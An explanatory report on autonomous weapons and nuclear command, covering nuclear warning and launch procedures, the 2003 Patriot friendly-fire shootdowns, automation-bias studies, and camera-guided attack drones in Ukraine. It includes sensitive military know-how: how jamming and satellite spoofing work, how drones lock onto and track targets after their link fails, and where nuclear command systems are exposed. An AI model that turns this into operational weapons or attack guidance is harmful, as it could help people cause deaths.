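# Technical and Security Problems of Autonomous Weapons and Nuclear Command

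## What autonomous weapons are and how nuclear forces are commanded

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator. Some are decades old, such as the ships' guns that shoot down incoming missiles. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, networks, command centres and procedures through which a country's leaders learn of a nuclear attack and order or withhold the use of their own nuclear weapons. Militaries have used software in air defence and missile warning since the 1950s, and are now giving it a larger role, increasingly with machine learning.

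The same engineering problems come up in both fields. A system may work on the test range but fail outside it, and its makers may be unable to show beforehand whether it will. An enemy will also try to jam, deceive or break into it.

### Who can stop the weapon

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". ("Engage" here means attack.) The definition does not require artificial intelligence. A radar-directed gun from the 1980s qualifies if it selects its own targets, while a sophisticated missile aimed at a target chosen by a pilot does not. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, writes that the Pentagon is pushing AI into weapons while nobody can agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon, but favors updating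 the department's definitions over replacing them.

Weapons are usually described by a person's role in the "loop" of finding, choosing and firing at targets. With a human in the loop, the system cannot attack until a person selects or approves the target. The US Department of Defense calls such a weapon semi-autonomous. With a human on the loop, the system attacks by itself unless a supervisor stops it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene after activation. The department counts both of these last two types as autonomous.

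The Patriot, a US Army air-defence missile system, can have its operator in, on or out of the loop with the same hardware. Its radar follows aircraft and missiles, and its computer classifies each track by speed, altitude, flight path and the reply to an electronic identification query. In semi-automatic mode, the computer recommends a shot and the launcher fires only if an operator approves, so the operator is in the loop. In automatic mode, the computer uses the same radar and classification rules but fires at whatever it has classified as a threat unless the operator cancels, so the operator is on the loop. If a ballistic missile arrives so fast that the operator has only a few seconds and no information beyond what the computer displays, the operator is in practice out of the loop, even though the setting has not changed. Saying that a human supervises the system therefore means little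 without knowing how long the human has to decide and what other information he or she has.

### The five functions of NC3

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's Project Maven, an early effort to analyse surveillance imagery with AI, separates two terms that people tend to run together. Nuclear command and control is the president's authority over nuclear operations, exercised down a chain of command. NC3 is the means: facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sets out the five functions of US doctrine:

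- Force management: assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying nuclear forces.
- Planning: drawing up and revising plans for nuclear use.
- Situation monitoring: collecting and assessing information on forces, possible targets and world events. Missile warning belongs here.
- Decision-making: reviewing the situation and consulting on whether to use nuclear weapons.
- Force direction: carrying out the decision, including a decision to stop, or to disable or destroy weapons.

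Nuclear command relies on more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate cited in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), and most of them also serve conventional forces. For example, the military has certified the AEHF communications satellites for nuclear orders, but they mostly carry conventional traffic (Hays, 2026, *On the Precipice*). Analysts call this shared use entanglement. Because of it, an attack on a satellite in a conventional war can look like preparation for a nuclear one, and new software can reach nuclear command through a conventional upgrade without anyone having decided to put it there.

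Other countries' nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems are built differently. Saltini and colleagues describe China's as simpler, with no Cold War hardware to retrofit. They describe India's and Pakistan's as more centralised, with fewer sites, so there is more concern that a single failure could disable the whole system.

### From satellite to launch crew

A missile fired from a silo in Russia at a silo in the American Midwest would take about half an hour to arrive. Hays puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack, and at only minutes for missiles fired from submarines or from within the region. The United States does not publish its timetable, so the times for the steps between launch and impact are only rough.

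Within about a minute of a missile launch, an infrared sensor on a warning satellite detects the heat of the rocket motor. The motor burns for a few minutes, after which the satellite has no plume to detect. About ten minutes after launch, early-warning radars such as the one at Clear in Alaska detect the warhead as it rises over their horizon. US procedure calls for both infrared and radar evidence because the two sensors work on different physics, so whatever causes a false reading in one is unlikely to cause one in the other.

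Officers have meanwhile opened a threat conference over secure lines to assess the data. If the evidence of an attack grows stronger, it becomes a missile attack conference and brings in the president, the secretary of defense and the head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces. A military aide carries the war plans in a briefcase. The president proves his identity with codes from a card and picks an option. The Pentagon's command centre then turns the choice into an emergency action message, a short encrypted order, and sends it by several routes at once, including very-low-frequency radio that reaches submerged submarines. Launch crews check the message against sealed codes, and two people must act together. Silo missiles can launch within a few minutes of a valid order, and nobody can recall them after launch.

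If radar evidence arrives at minute twelve, the conference takes three minutes, and sending the order and launching take five, the president has ten of the thirty minutes left to understand the situation and decide.

That deadline applies only if the president wants to launch the silo missiles before the warheads land, so a good part of the time pressure comes from policy rather than missile flight time. Submarines at sea would survive, and bombers can take off and turn back. Hays lists three postures: launching on warning, launching after the first detonations, and riding out the attack before responding. The US government deliberately leaves open which it would adopt.

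### Always and never

Nuclear command systems must be designed so that the weapons always work when the president properly orders their use and never work otherwise. Hays calls the first requirement positive control and the second negative control.

A simple calculation shows why preventing wrongful launches conflicts with ensuring that genuine orders are carried out. Suppose each of two launch officers independently has probability *a* of failing to act on a genuine order and probability *b* of acting on a false one. If both officers must turn a key, a genuine order fails with probability 2*a* − *a*², and a false order causes a launch with probability *b*². If either key is enough, these probabilities become *a*² and 2*b* − *b*². When *a* and *b* are both 1%, requiring both keys instead of either one cuts the chance that a false order causes a launch from about 2% to 0.01%, but raises the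 chance that a genuine order fails from 0.01% to about 2%.

Designers can recover much of the loss by sending the order to many crews along many routes, but each added route is another way for a forged message to enter. The figure of *b*² also depends on the officers' errors being independent. Two officers who trust the same false message will fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

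The trade-off recurs throughout the chain. A lower alarm threshold misses fewer attacks but produces more false alarms. Permissive action links, the electronic locks on most US nuclear weapons, prevent unauthorised arming partly by slowing everything down. Hays points out that their designers intended this delay, and that it fits poorly with software tuned for speed. But a sensor that better distinguishes attacks from other events reduces both missed attacks and false alarms, and this is the best argument for AI in warning. Hays allows that clearer data could give leaders more time to confer. It could equally lead planners to expect a faster answer.

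### Rules, trained networks and language models

How far people can trust such a sensor depends on the type of software that interprets its data. Missile-warning systems use rule-based software to identify a launch and its trajectory, and people then validate the result, according to Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*. Engineers write the rules in this type of software. A rule might raise an alert if a heat source exceeds a certain brightness, lasts a certain number of seconds and moves as a ballistic missile would. A reviewer can read the rule, look for cases it misses and work out the output for any reading. Large rule-based programs still have bugs, some of them serious, but an engineer can trace a wrong answer to the line that produced it.

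A neural network has no such line. Engineers feed it labelled examples while a training procedure adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the outputs match the labels. Anyone with access can print out the weights, but using them to explain why the network classified one plume as a missile and another as a refinery fire is a research problem.

Mishra and Reiner connect nuclear planners' preference for transparent and predictable software with determinism, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. But determinism doesn't seem to separate such software from neural networks, since a network with frozen weights can be deterministic too. The difference is that engineers can't predict what the network will do with an input nobody has tried.

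Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which it is used. A network trained on the plumes of older missiles may have to process data from a new motor, a new launch site or unusual weather. Mishra and Reiner note that narrow AI often needs retraining when its environment changes. Noticing the change is harder than retraining, since the network can return a confident score whether or not conditions have changed. Some shift is unavoidable in nuclear warning. Nobody has ever recorded a large missile attack, so developers have to rely on test launches, space launches and simulations.

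A language model is a neural network trained on text that answers questions and, with tools, carries out tasks. It is even harder to predict because its input and output can be any text. Most systems choose words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Operators can turn the randomness off, but a slight rewording of the question may still change the answer. The model's written explanation of its reasoning may not match the computation that produced the answer. Shanahan judged in September 2025 that language models were too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that informs nuclear decisions. Models have become much more capable since then, which weakens the objection that they are brittle more than the objection that they are opaque.

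### Reliability, verification and interference

Reliability is the probability that a system does its job under stated conditions for a stated time. System verification means showing by test, analysis or proof that a system meets its specification. The US military has a formal version of verification for nuclear command, called certification, and Hays reports that the current infrared warning satellites are certified. The instructions that govern certification are secret, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding it is. Hays also reports that the military is deploying networks of many smaller satellites, some of them commercial, faster than anyone is deciding how to certify them or how much weight to give their lower-quality data.

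Treaty verification, unlike software verification, means checking that another state keeps an agreement. American and Russian inspectors did this at each other's bases under New START, the treaty limiting both countries' long-range nuclear forces. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor, as Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes. Inspectors can confirm that a country is within its missile limit without learning whether the missiles work, and verifying a missile's software doesn't require telling a foreign government anything.

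Adversarial interference is anything an enemy does to make a system fail. Jamming drowns a radio signal in noise, and spoofing substitutes a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. An enemy can also attack a machine-learning model by altering an input so that the model misreads it, or by planting material in the training data. Ordinary reliability figures are little help in predicting failures of this kind. A part that fails by chance once in 10,000 hours will probably not fail in the worst minute of a war, but an enemy can time interference for that minute.

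### AI in US nuclear command in late 2026

American officers have been fairly open about what they want from AI. General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, said in November 2024 that he would like to give a president options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours, according to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). Other officers in the same report wanted software to predict equipment failures and to find the fastest secure route for an order. Cotton's successor, Richard Correll, spoke of sensing, analysis, planning, logistics and command and control in GovCIO Media & Research's *Stratcom Commander*. The Air Force has a more modest wish. It wants one AI interface for maintenance data on its Minuteman III missiles, which is now spread across about 60 systems, according to TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach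 80 years*.

All of them rule out letting a machine decide on nuclear use, in line with what the United States and China agreed in November 2024. According to TWZ, Major General Ty Neuman told an audience that AI must choose message routes because a human operator could not tell which of a hundred paths an enemy had compromised. He also said that a human must stay in the loop because the AI's data might be corrupt. It is not obvious how an operator who cannot tell which paths are compromised could tell whether the AI's data is corrupt.

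There is little public evidence of actual use. Mishra and Reiner report that NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, has a tool called Pathfinder that combines data from more than 300 military, government and commercial sensors into one picture. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that early warning remains semi-automated, with people interpreting the results. In 2024, Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to filter out false missile tracks by speed, shape and altitude. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for a tool to connect satellite, radar and intelligence data, but neither project is evidence of a system in service.

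Observers read this record differently. Shanahan found no evidence in September 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3. Hays wrote in January 2026 that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points. Yet Saltini and colleagues thought it highly likely that integration of cutting-edge AI had already begun, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from September 2026, states that integration is under way without the necessary safeguards.

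The disagreement is partly over what counts as AI, since Mishra and Reiner include decades-old rule-based software. Saltini and colleagues also rely on work that OpenAI and Anthropic have done with the government's nuclear weapons laboratories. That work consists of research and model evaluation, so it is little evidence of what is used in the chain from satellite to launch crew.

In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, probably the most useful recent assessment, Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in June that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They reported some progress on AI for NC3 cybersecurity and noted that the military had used AI for intelligence and planning in its operations in Iran.

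Intelligence analysis can still affect nuclear decisions indirectly, however. Shanahan worries most that AI will shape an assessment somewhere in the conventional military and that the assessment will reach a president without any indication that AI was used. He wants leaders to require, at a minimum, that analysts disclose any use of generative AI in work that supports nuclear options.

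## Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003

During the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, a US Air Force F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had been tracking it. Patriot did well against its intended targets. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were protecting, with eight clear successes and one probable success.

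Britain published a fairly full account of the Tornado's loss, but the task force's full report is secret, and its public summary has only a sentence or so on each of the two American cases.

### How a battery classifies a track

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control van for the crew and several launchers. The computer combines successive radar echoes into a track and updates its position, altitude, speed and heading as new echoes arrive. It compares the track with stored criteria for each type of threat. A ballistic missile is fast and falls along an arc, from which the computer can predict the point of impact. An anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, descends straight towards the radar. Aircraft are usually slower and change direction.

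The battery also sends a coded radio query, called identification friend or foe (IFF), and a transponder on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4. A valid reply marks the track as friendly, but the lack of a reply is ambiguous because a missile has no transponder and a friendly aircraft may have a broken one.

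In automatic mode, the computer ranks the threats, calculates when each will come within range, assigns a launcher and fires, unless the crew cancels or has left the launchers in standby. Crews need this mode for heavy attacks, when more missiles arrive than they can handle one by one. The software was rule-based and used no machine learning.

### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, the second of a pair of Royal Air Force Tornados was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot missile hit it at just under 18,000 feet and killed the pilot and navigator instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) contains the RAF board of inquiry's findings.

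When the Tornado began its descent, its flight profile met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide. The board thought the programmers should have based them on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them, queried it by IFF and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

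The IFF query failed because of faults at both ends. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 transponder before engine start and found it working, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered a single query during the whole mission. The likeliest cause was a power failure of a kind that might not show in the cockpit. Procedures existed for an aircraft whose IFF had failed, but the crew could use them only if they knew about the failure. At the battery, nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. (The missing codes mattered only if the Tornado could still answer in Mode 1, and the published findings leave that open.)

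The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board judged that the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder if they had had a wider picture of the airspace. The planners of the return route had not accounted for the positions of the Patriot batteries and the arcs of their missiles.

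The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and drilled them on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. If this crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. But if the track had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have led to the crew's deaths.

According to the board, the crew launched the missile, so a human was at least formally in the loop. Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) argues that a person who must authorise each attack is a natural fail-safe, because they can halt a weapon that has begun to go wrong. That seems right when the person can tell that it has gone wrong. The Patriot crew had a minute to decide, based on a symbol and the lack of an IFF response, and almost everything they knew about the target came from the system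 they were supposed to check.

### The F-16 and the F/A-18

On 24 March an F-16 pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at a Patriot radar south of Najaf. Nobody was hurt. Fox News reported that the Patriot had mistakenly tracked the fighter and that the pilot attacked the radar in response. According to the Defense Science Board, the pilot believed the battery was an enemy surface-to-air missile system. The Patriot's automation seems to have produced the unwanted track, which set off a warning in the cockpit, and the pilot then misidentified the radar. IFF could not help the pilot, because it lets a battery query an aircraft but gives a pilot no way to query a radar on the ground.

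A Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18 on 2 April. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names its pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had classified the target as a ballistic missile, although a fighter in ordinary flight looks very little like one. According to the usual account, Patriot operators were looking at a false ballistic-missile track when an order went out to bring the launchers from standby to ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so making the launchers ready caused them to fire.

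If that account is right, this is the only one of the three cases in which the weapon fired by itself, and the human contribution was to change the launcher's status when nobody had thought through the effect. The Defense Science Board's public summary neither confirms nor contradicts that account. The task force wrote that the incidents generally involved a complex chain of failures and that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes.

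The task force did identify three general shortfalls. First, Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Second, Patriot, the AWACS radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis air-defence ships did not share and match their tracks as people tended to assume, so a battery could be largely on its own. Third, the Army had set Patriot up for a different war. The protocol was largely automatic and the operators had learned to trust the software, but the sky was full of friendly aircraft.

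### Why a rare error was likely to happen somewhere

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the campaign, and about 60 Patriot fire units (roughly, batteries) were in the region. If every unit had observed every sortie once, they would have made 2.46 million observations. No unit saw every sortie, because a radar covers only part of a country, but a radar can have several chances to misclassify an aircraft in one flight. The task force put the possible observations "in the millions" and concluded that even very unlikely failures could cause a shootdown.

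Suppose each observation independently has a probability *p* of leading to a wrongful shot. The chance of at least one wrongful shot over *N* observations is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, or approximately 1 − e^(−*Np*). The table gives the result for 2.46 million observations and for a tenth as many.

| Chance of a wrongful shot per observation | At least one in 246,000 observations | At least one in 2.46 million observations |
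| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 | 91% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 22% | 91% |
| 1 in 10 million | 2.4% | 22% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.2% | 2.4% |

At the higher number of observations, the error rate would have to be below about one in 48 million to give a 95% chance of getting through the campaign without a wrongful shot.

The rarity of real targets made this worse. The task force set nine missile engagements against 41,000 friendly sorties, a ratio it rounded to 4,000 to 1. Patriots shot down only about one friendly sortie in 20,000, which sounds excellent. But they engaged eleven targets in the incidents the task force describes, and two of the eleven were friendly. (Nuclear warning is a more extreme case, since its sensors watch all year for an attack that has never come.)

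The argument is sound within limits, but it relies heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. The Tornado was an unusual case among the two million observations. Its transponder had probably been silent for hours, its route took it down towards a battery that lacked codes and communications, and the criteria were loose enough to include it. For an aircraft in that position, the chance of a wrongful shot was perhaps one in ten or one in two, while for most other sorties it was close to zero. The errors were also linked across batteries, because a loose rule in shared software affects every battery that uses it. Scharre argues more generally that a failure mode repeated in every weapon of a type could make large numbers of them fail at once.

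An average error rate of one in a million may come from errors that cluster in a few recognisable situations. That would be somewhat encouraging, because a few specific repairs might remove most of the errors without engineers having to improve everything a little. The British recommended an IFF check between every aircraft and a control authority after take-off, and a cockpit warning for every way the Tornado's IFF could fail. The Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4 and giving aircraft safe corridors for their return.

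### Automation bias

The task force also wanted Patriot operators to have more involvement and control. The benefit would depend on how operators respond to a machine's advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, define automation bias as relying on a decision aid more than its reliability warrants. It can lead a person to act on a wrong alert, or to fail to act because no alert came. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is preferring one's own judgement to an algorithm's output despite evidence that the algorithm is better.

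Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment on 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants had to decide from a few visible features whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or to an adversary. They practised five times with feedback, then did ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer and some features were partly or wholly hidden.

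After answering, participants usually received a recommendation from either "an AI algorithm" or "a human analyst". The experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing, and randomised whether the advice was right. Participants could then change their answers. In control rounds, they received no advice and could not revise their answers.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The predicted probability of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. It rose to 25% for those in the middle and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. Participants who got every practice round right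 switched 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

Much of this switching may not have been bias. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, or 53%, when guessing would give 50%. People who do little better than guessing have good reason to take advice from a system described as extensively tested. The switching rate also combines responses to good and bad advice, so it measures reliance rather than excessive reliance.

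*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a follow-up study, separated the two by giving the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. It compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample who were similar in age and education. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages seem to include trials in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the statistical model predicts switching rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

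The cadets started out much better at the task (77% right during practice, against 52% for the public), but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that. A harder problem is that the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and ChatGPT was released in between. The researchers argue that the comparison is still valid, but the timing makes it harder to attribute the difference to military training.

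Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in about 45% of trials in both groups, which would make it a far bigger problem than automation bias. That figure is probably inflated, because the trials they counted appear to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. They counted 1,592 trials for the public, which is close to the total number of rounds with AI advice: 702 people did five easier rounds each, with advice in about 45% of them, or about 1,580 rounds. If rounds with agreement were included, a participant who answered correctly, saw that the AI agreed and kept the answer would count as having rejected good advice.

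Neither experiment closely reproduces the conditions in a Patriot van. The participants had not spent months using a system that was nearly always right, which probably matters a good deal. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If this holds for Patriot crews, improving the software makes each remaining error harder for them to catch.

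"Bias" may also be the wrong word for what happened to the Tornado, because the Patriot crew did what the Army had trained them to do. Kahn and colleagues note that when standing procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation that wrote the procedures is at fault, not the individual operator.

### USS Vincennes and the case against manual control

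On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes*, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this identification in favour of their own, which was wrong.

This account gives the system a little too much credit. The ship's recorded data showed an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but the crew had to piece this together from their displays. Some of them reported a descending aircraft with a military code, and the crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Still, the computer had the correct data, and the errors arose as the crew read it and reported to the captain. If the crew had trusted the system's data more, the passengers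 would probably have lived.

Whether an automatic mode would have held fire depends on its rules. The airliner was flying towards the ship and not answering its radio warnings, so a system with a rule as loose as the Patriot's rule for anti-radiation missiles might have shot it down sooner, killing the same people.

The *Vincennes* and Tornado incidents are better understood as failures of information than as arguments for more or less human control, which would suggest different remedies for each. The *Vincennes* crew misread good data, while the Patriot crew had a bad classification and nothing to check it against. A working transponder would have prevented the Tornado shootdown, and tighter criteria might well have done so, without any change to the automation. An extra approval step by a crew with the same screen and training would probably not have prevented it.

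More human control also takes more time. The Defense Science Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require automatic operation, and expected future batteries to face missiles and aircraft at the same time. An operator who slows the system down to protect friendly aircraft may let a missile through, and this problem is harder in defence against nuclear missiles.

### Later shootdowns

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg*, which has the same Aegis system as *Vincennes*, fired at two US Navy F/A-18F fighters and destroyed one, Task & Purpose reported. Both aviators ejected. The destroyed fighter had been preparing to land on the carrier *Harry S. Truman* after a mission against the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement in Yemen.

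The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. According to the summary in *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026), the investigators blamed insufficient joint training, shortcomings in internal checks and a lack of cohesion among the naval units. These causes are human and organisational, though one could say much the same of the Patriot cases. The findings do not establish whether the computer or a sailor first identified the jets as a threat, so *Gettysburg* is weak evidence about automation either way.

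On 2 March 2026, early in the US war with Iran, "Kuwaiti air defenses" mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived. Kuwait has Patriot batteries, and early rumours wrongly blamed a ground-based system of that kind.

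By the next day, people familiar with the incident instead suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. Rogoway (2026), writing for TWZ, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that a single F/A-18 fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace.

Video that appeared later that week seems to show the two types of aircraft close together, but its authenticity is unconfirmed. In *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*, Newdick (2026) asked a former F/A-18 pilot whether the missiles could have been launched accidentally. "Once, yes. Twice, no way. Thrice?" the pilot answered. The pilot thought it barely plausible that ground controllers had misdirected the Kuwaiti pilot. Newdick cites a precedent for misidentification at close range. In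 1994, the pilots of two US F-15s visually misidentified two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq and shot them down, killing 26 people.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, still lists the three F-15Es as losses to friendly fire without giving a cause. It is also unclear whether their IFF was on. On present evidence, a pilot probably fired at aircraft he could see. If so, the incident is a poor example of automation failing.

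The US lost another fighter on 4 December 2026, when an F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after what the military called "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft, according to Scripps News' *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz due to 'incorrect targeting'* (2026). The finding is preliminary, and the military has not said how the other aircraft identified the F-16 as a target.

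## Drones that find targets by camera when jammed in Ukraine

Jammers in Ukraine often cut the radio link to small attack drones, so the pilot cannot control the last few seconds of an attack. Engineers on both sides have responded with software on the drone that keeps steering towards the target by camera after the link fails. The pilot cannot overrule this software once the link is lost, whereas a Patriot crew in 2003 had about a minute to overrule its computer.

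Most of these weapons are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small four-propeller aircraft that carry up to 1.5 kilograms of explosive and crash into their targets. The pilot wears goggles that show video from the drone's front camera. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) describes Jajcay's six months as a volunteer on a Ukrainian FPV team. He considered the unreliable radio link by far the greatest obstacle. Enemy jamming alone brought down the drone in 31% of his team's sorties.

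### How jamming and spoofing work

An FPV drone needs two radio links, one for the pilot's commands and one for the video coming back. A jammer fills their frequencies with noise. A link survives if its signal is strong enough relative to the noise at the receiver, and in open air the strength of both falls with the square of the distance. Suppose the pilot is 10 km from a target, and a jammer as powerful as the pilot's transmitter is beside the target. When the drone is 200 metres from the target, the jammer is about 50 times closer to it than the pilot is, so the noise reaches the drone about 2,500 times as strong as the commands. The video receiver is next to the pilot, about as far from the jammer as from the drone, but a jammer running on a vehicle's power supply can transmit far more strongly than a drone with a small battery.

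Russian units use portable jammers that protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres, and larger ones with generators that cover wide areas, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 think-tank study based on dozens of interviews. About 3% of Jajcay's sorties failed because of Ukrainian jamming that nobody had warned the team about.

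Satellite navigation is easier to disrupt because the satellites are some 20,000 km away and their signals arrive very weak. Jamming leaves a receiver with no position, while spoofing gives it a false one. If a spoofed receiver reports that a drone is 2 km east of its true position, the autopilot flies west to compensate and ends up 2 km off course. Unless another sensor gives a conflicting reading, nothing on board indicates a fault. Jajcay's drones had no satellite receivers, so spoofing is mostly a problem for long-range drones. Those flying into Russia have to cross a belt of electronic warfare about 60 km wide along the border.

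### What the remedies cost

With frequency hopping, the transmitter and receiver switch channels in a shared pattern, so a jammer has to spread its power over many channels. Hopping requires better radios than most cheap drones have. In 2022, Russian jamming defeated an older fixed-frequency drone made by the American company Skydio.

A fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone replaces the radio link. According to Jajcay, a drone with 10 km of cable cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled one. The cable can snag on obstacles, or tangle if the drone circles a target or doubles back. Several operators he knew refused to use fibre-optic drones.

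A drone can navigate by comparing the roads, rivers and shape of the land its camera sees with stored satellite images, according to Ukraine's defence ministry, as reported by Euromaidan Press. This works only where the camera has a clear view of distinctive ground. Jamming doesn't always push militaries towards autonomy, because they can also improve the satellite receiver itself. Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026), from 3 December, reports that Russian guided bombs became much more accurate this year despite Ukrainian jamming, which researchers attribute to modernised satellite navigation.

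The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes a guidance module, costing $50 to $100, that steers an FPV drone through the last stretch of its attack. If the pilot marks the target from a kilometre away and jamming covers the final 300 metres, a drone flying at 20 metres per second has to steer itself through the jamming for only 15 seconds.

### From lock to impact

With VGI-9, one of the most widely used Ukrainian guidance systems, the pilot flies to the area and searches for a target in the video, using a magnified inset. The display also shows the signal-to-noise ratio. If the ratio drops towards zero, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds altitude, speed and direction until the drone has passed through the jamming. Other products automate part of the search. For example, ZIR System's software detects people, vehicles and artillery from about a kilometre away.

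The pilot then locks the target. In The Fourth Law's system, the pilot flips a switch, which puts a red square around the target and hands control to the system. The lock doesn't have to be exact. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex said his system had been trained on objects such as cars and motorcycles, and that it adjusts a mark he sets from two or three kilometres away (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025, *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*).

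During tracking, one algorithm follows the target from one video frame to the next, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps updating the target's outline. A simple tracker searches the new frame near the target's last position for the patch that best matches the earlier image of the target. If that patch is left of where it should be, the drone turns left.

Drone makers publish little about what happens when smoke or a tree hides the target. Tracking software commonly gives each match a score. When the score falls too low, the software extrapolates the target's last movement and searches a wider area until it finds another match, which may be a different truck in the same convoy. A pilot watching the video can notice the mistake, but not when jamming has cut the video link.

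If a VGI-9 pilot still has a link just before impact, they can nudge the drone towards a weak point in the tank's armour. Without the link, the drone will probably still hit some part of the tank, which may disable the tank without destroying it.

### What people still decide

According to Pavlov and Hunder, Ukraine maintains that a human must make any decision to strike. Russia's developers similarly say that an operator determines the target for the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that went into serial production in May 2025, and the drone then strikes by itself (Institute for the Study of War, 2025). Under the Pentagon's definitions, these drones are semi-autonomous, like many homing missiles. A human is in the loop but may be unable to stop the attack once the drone has locked on to its target.

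In other designs, the human choice comes before launch. TSN's *How AI-guided Lancet drone reached central Kyiv* quotes a retired Ukrainian major, Oleksii Hetman, as saying that such Russian drones store a picture or short video of the object and search for a match. If the picture shows a particular building, a person has chosen the target, but if it shows a type of vehicle and the drone attacks whichever one it finds, the drone has selected the target and is an autonomous weapon. It is unclear from Hetman's description which is more common.

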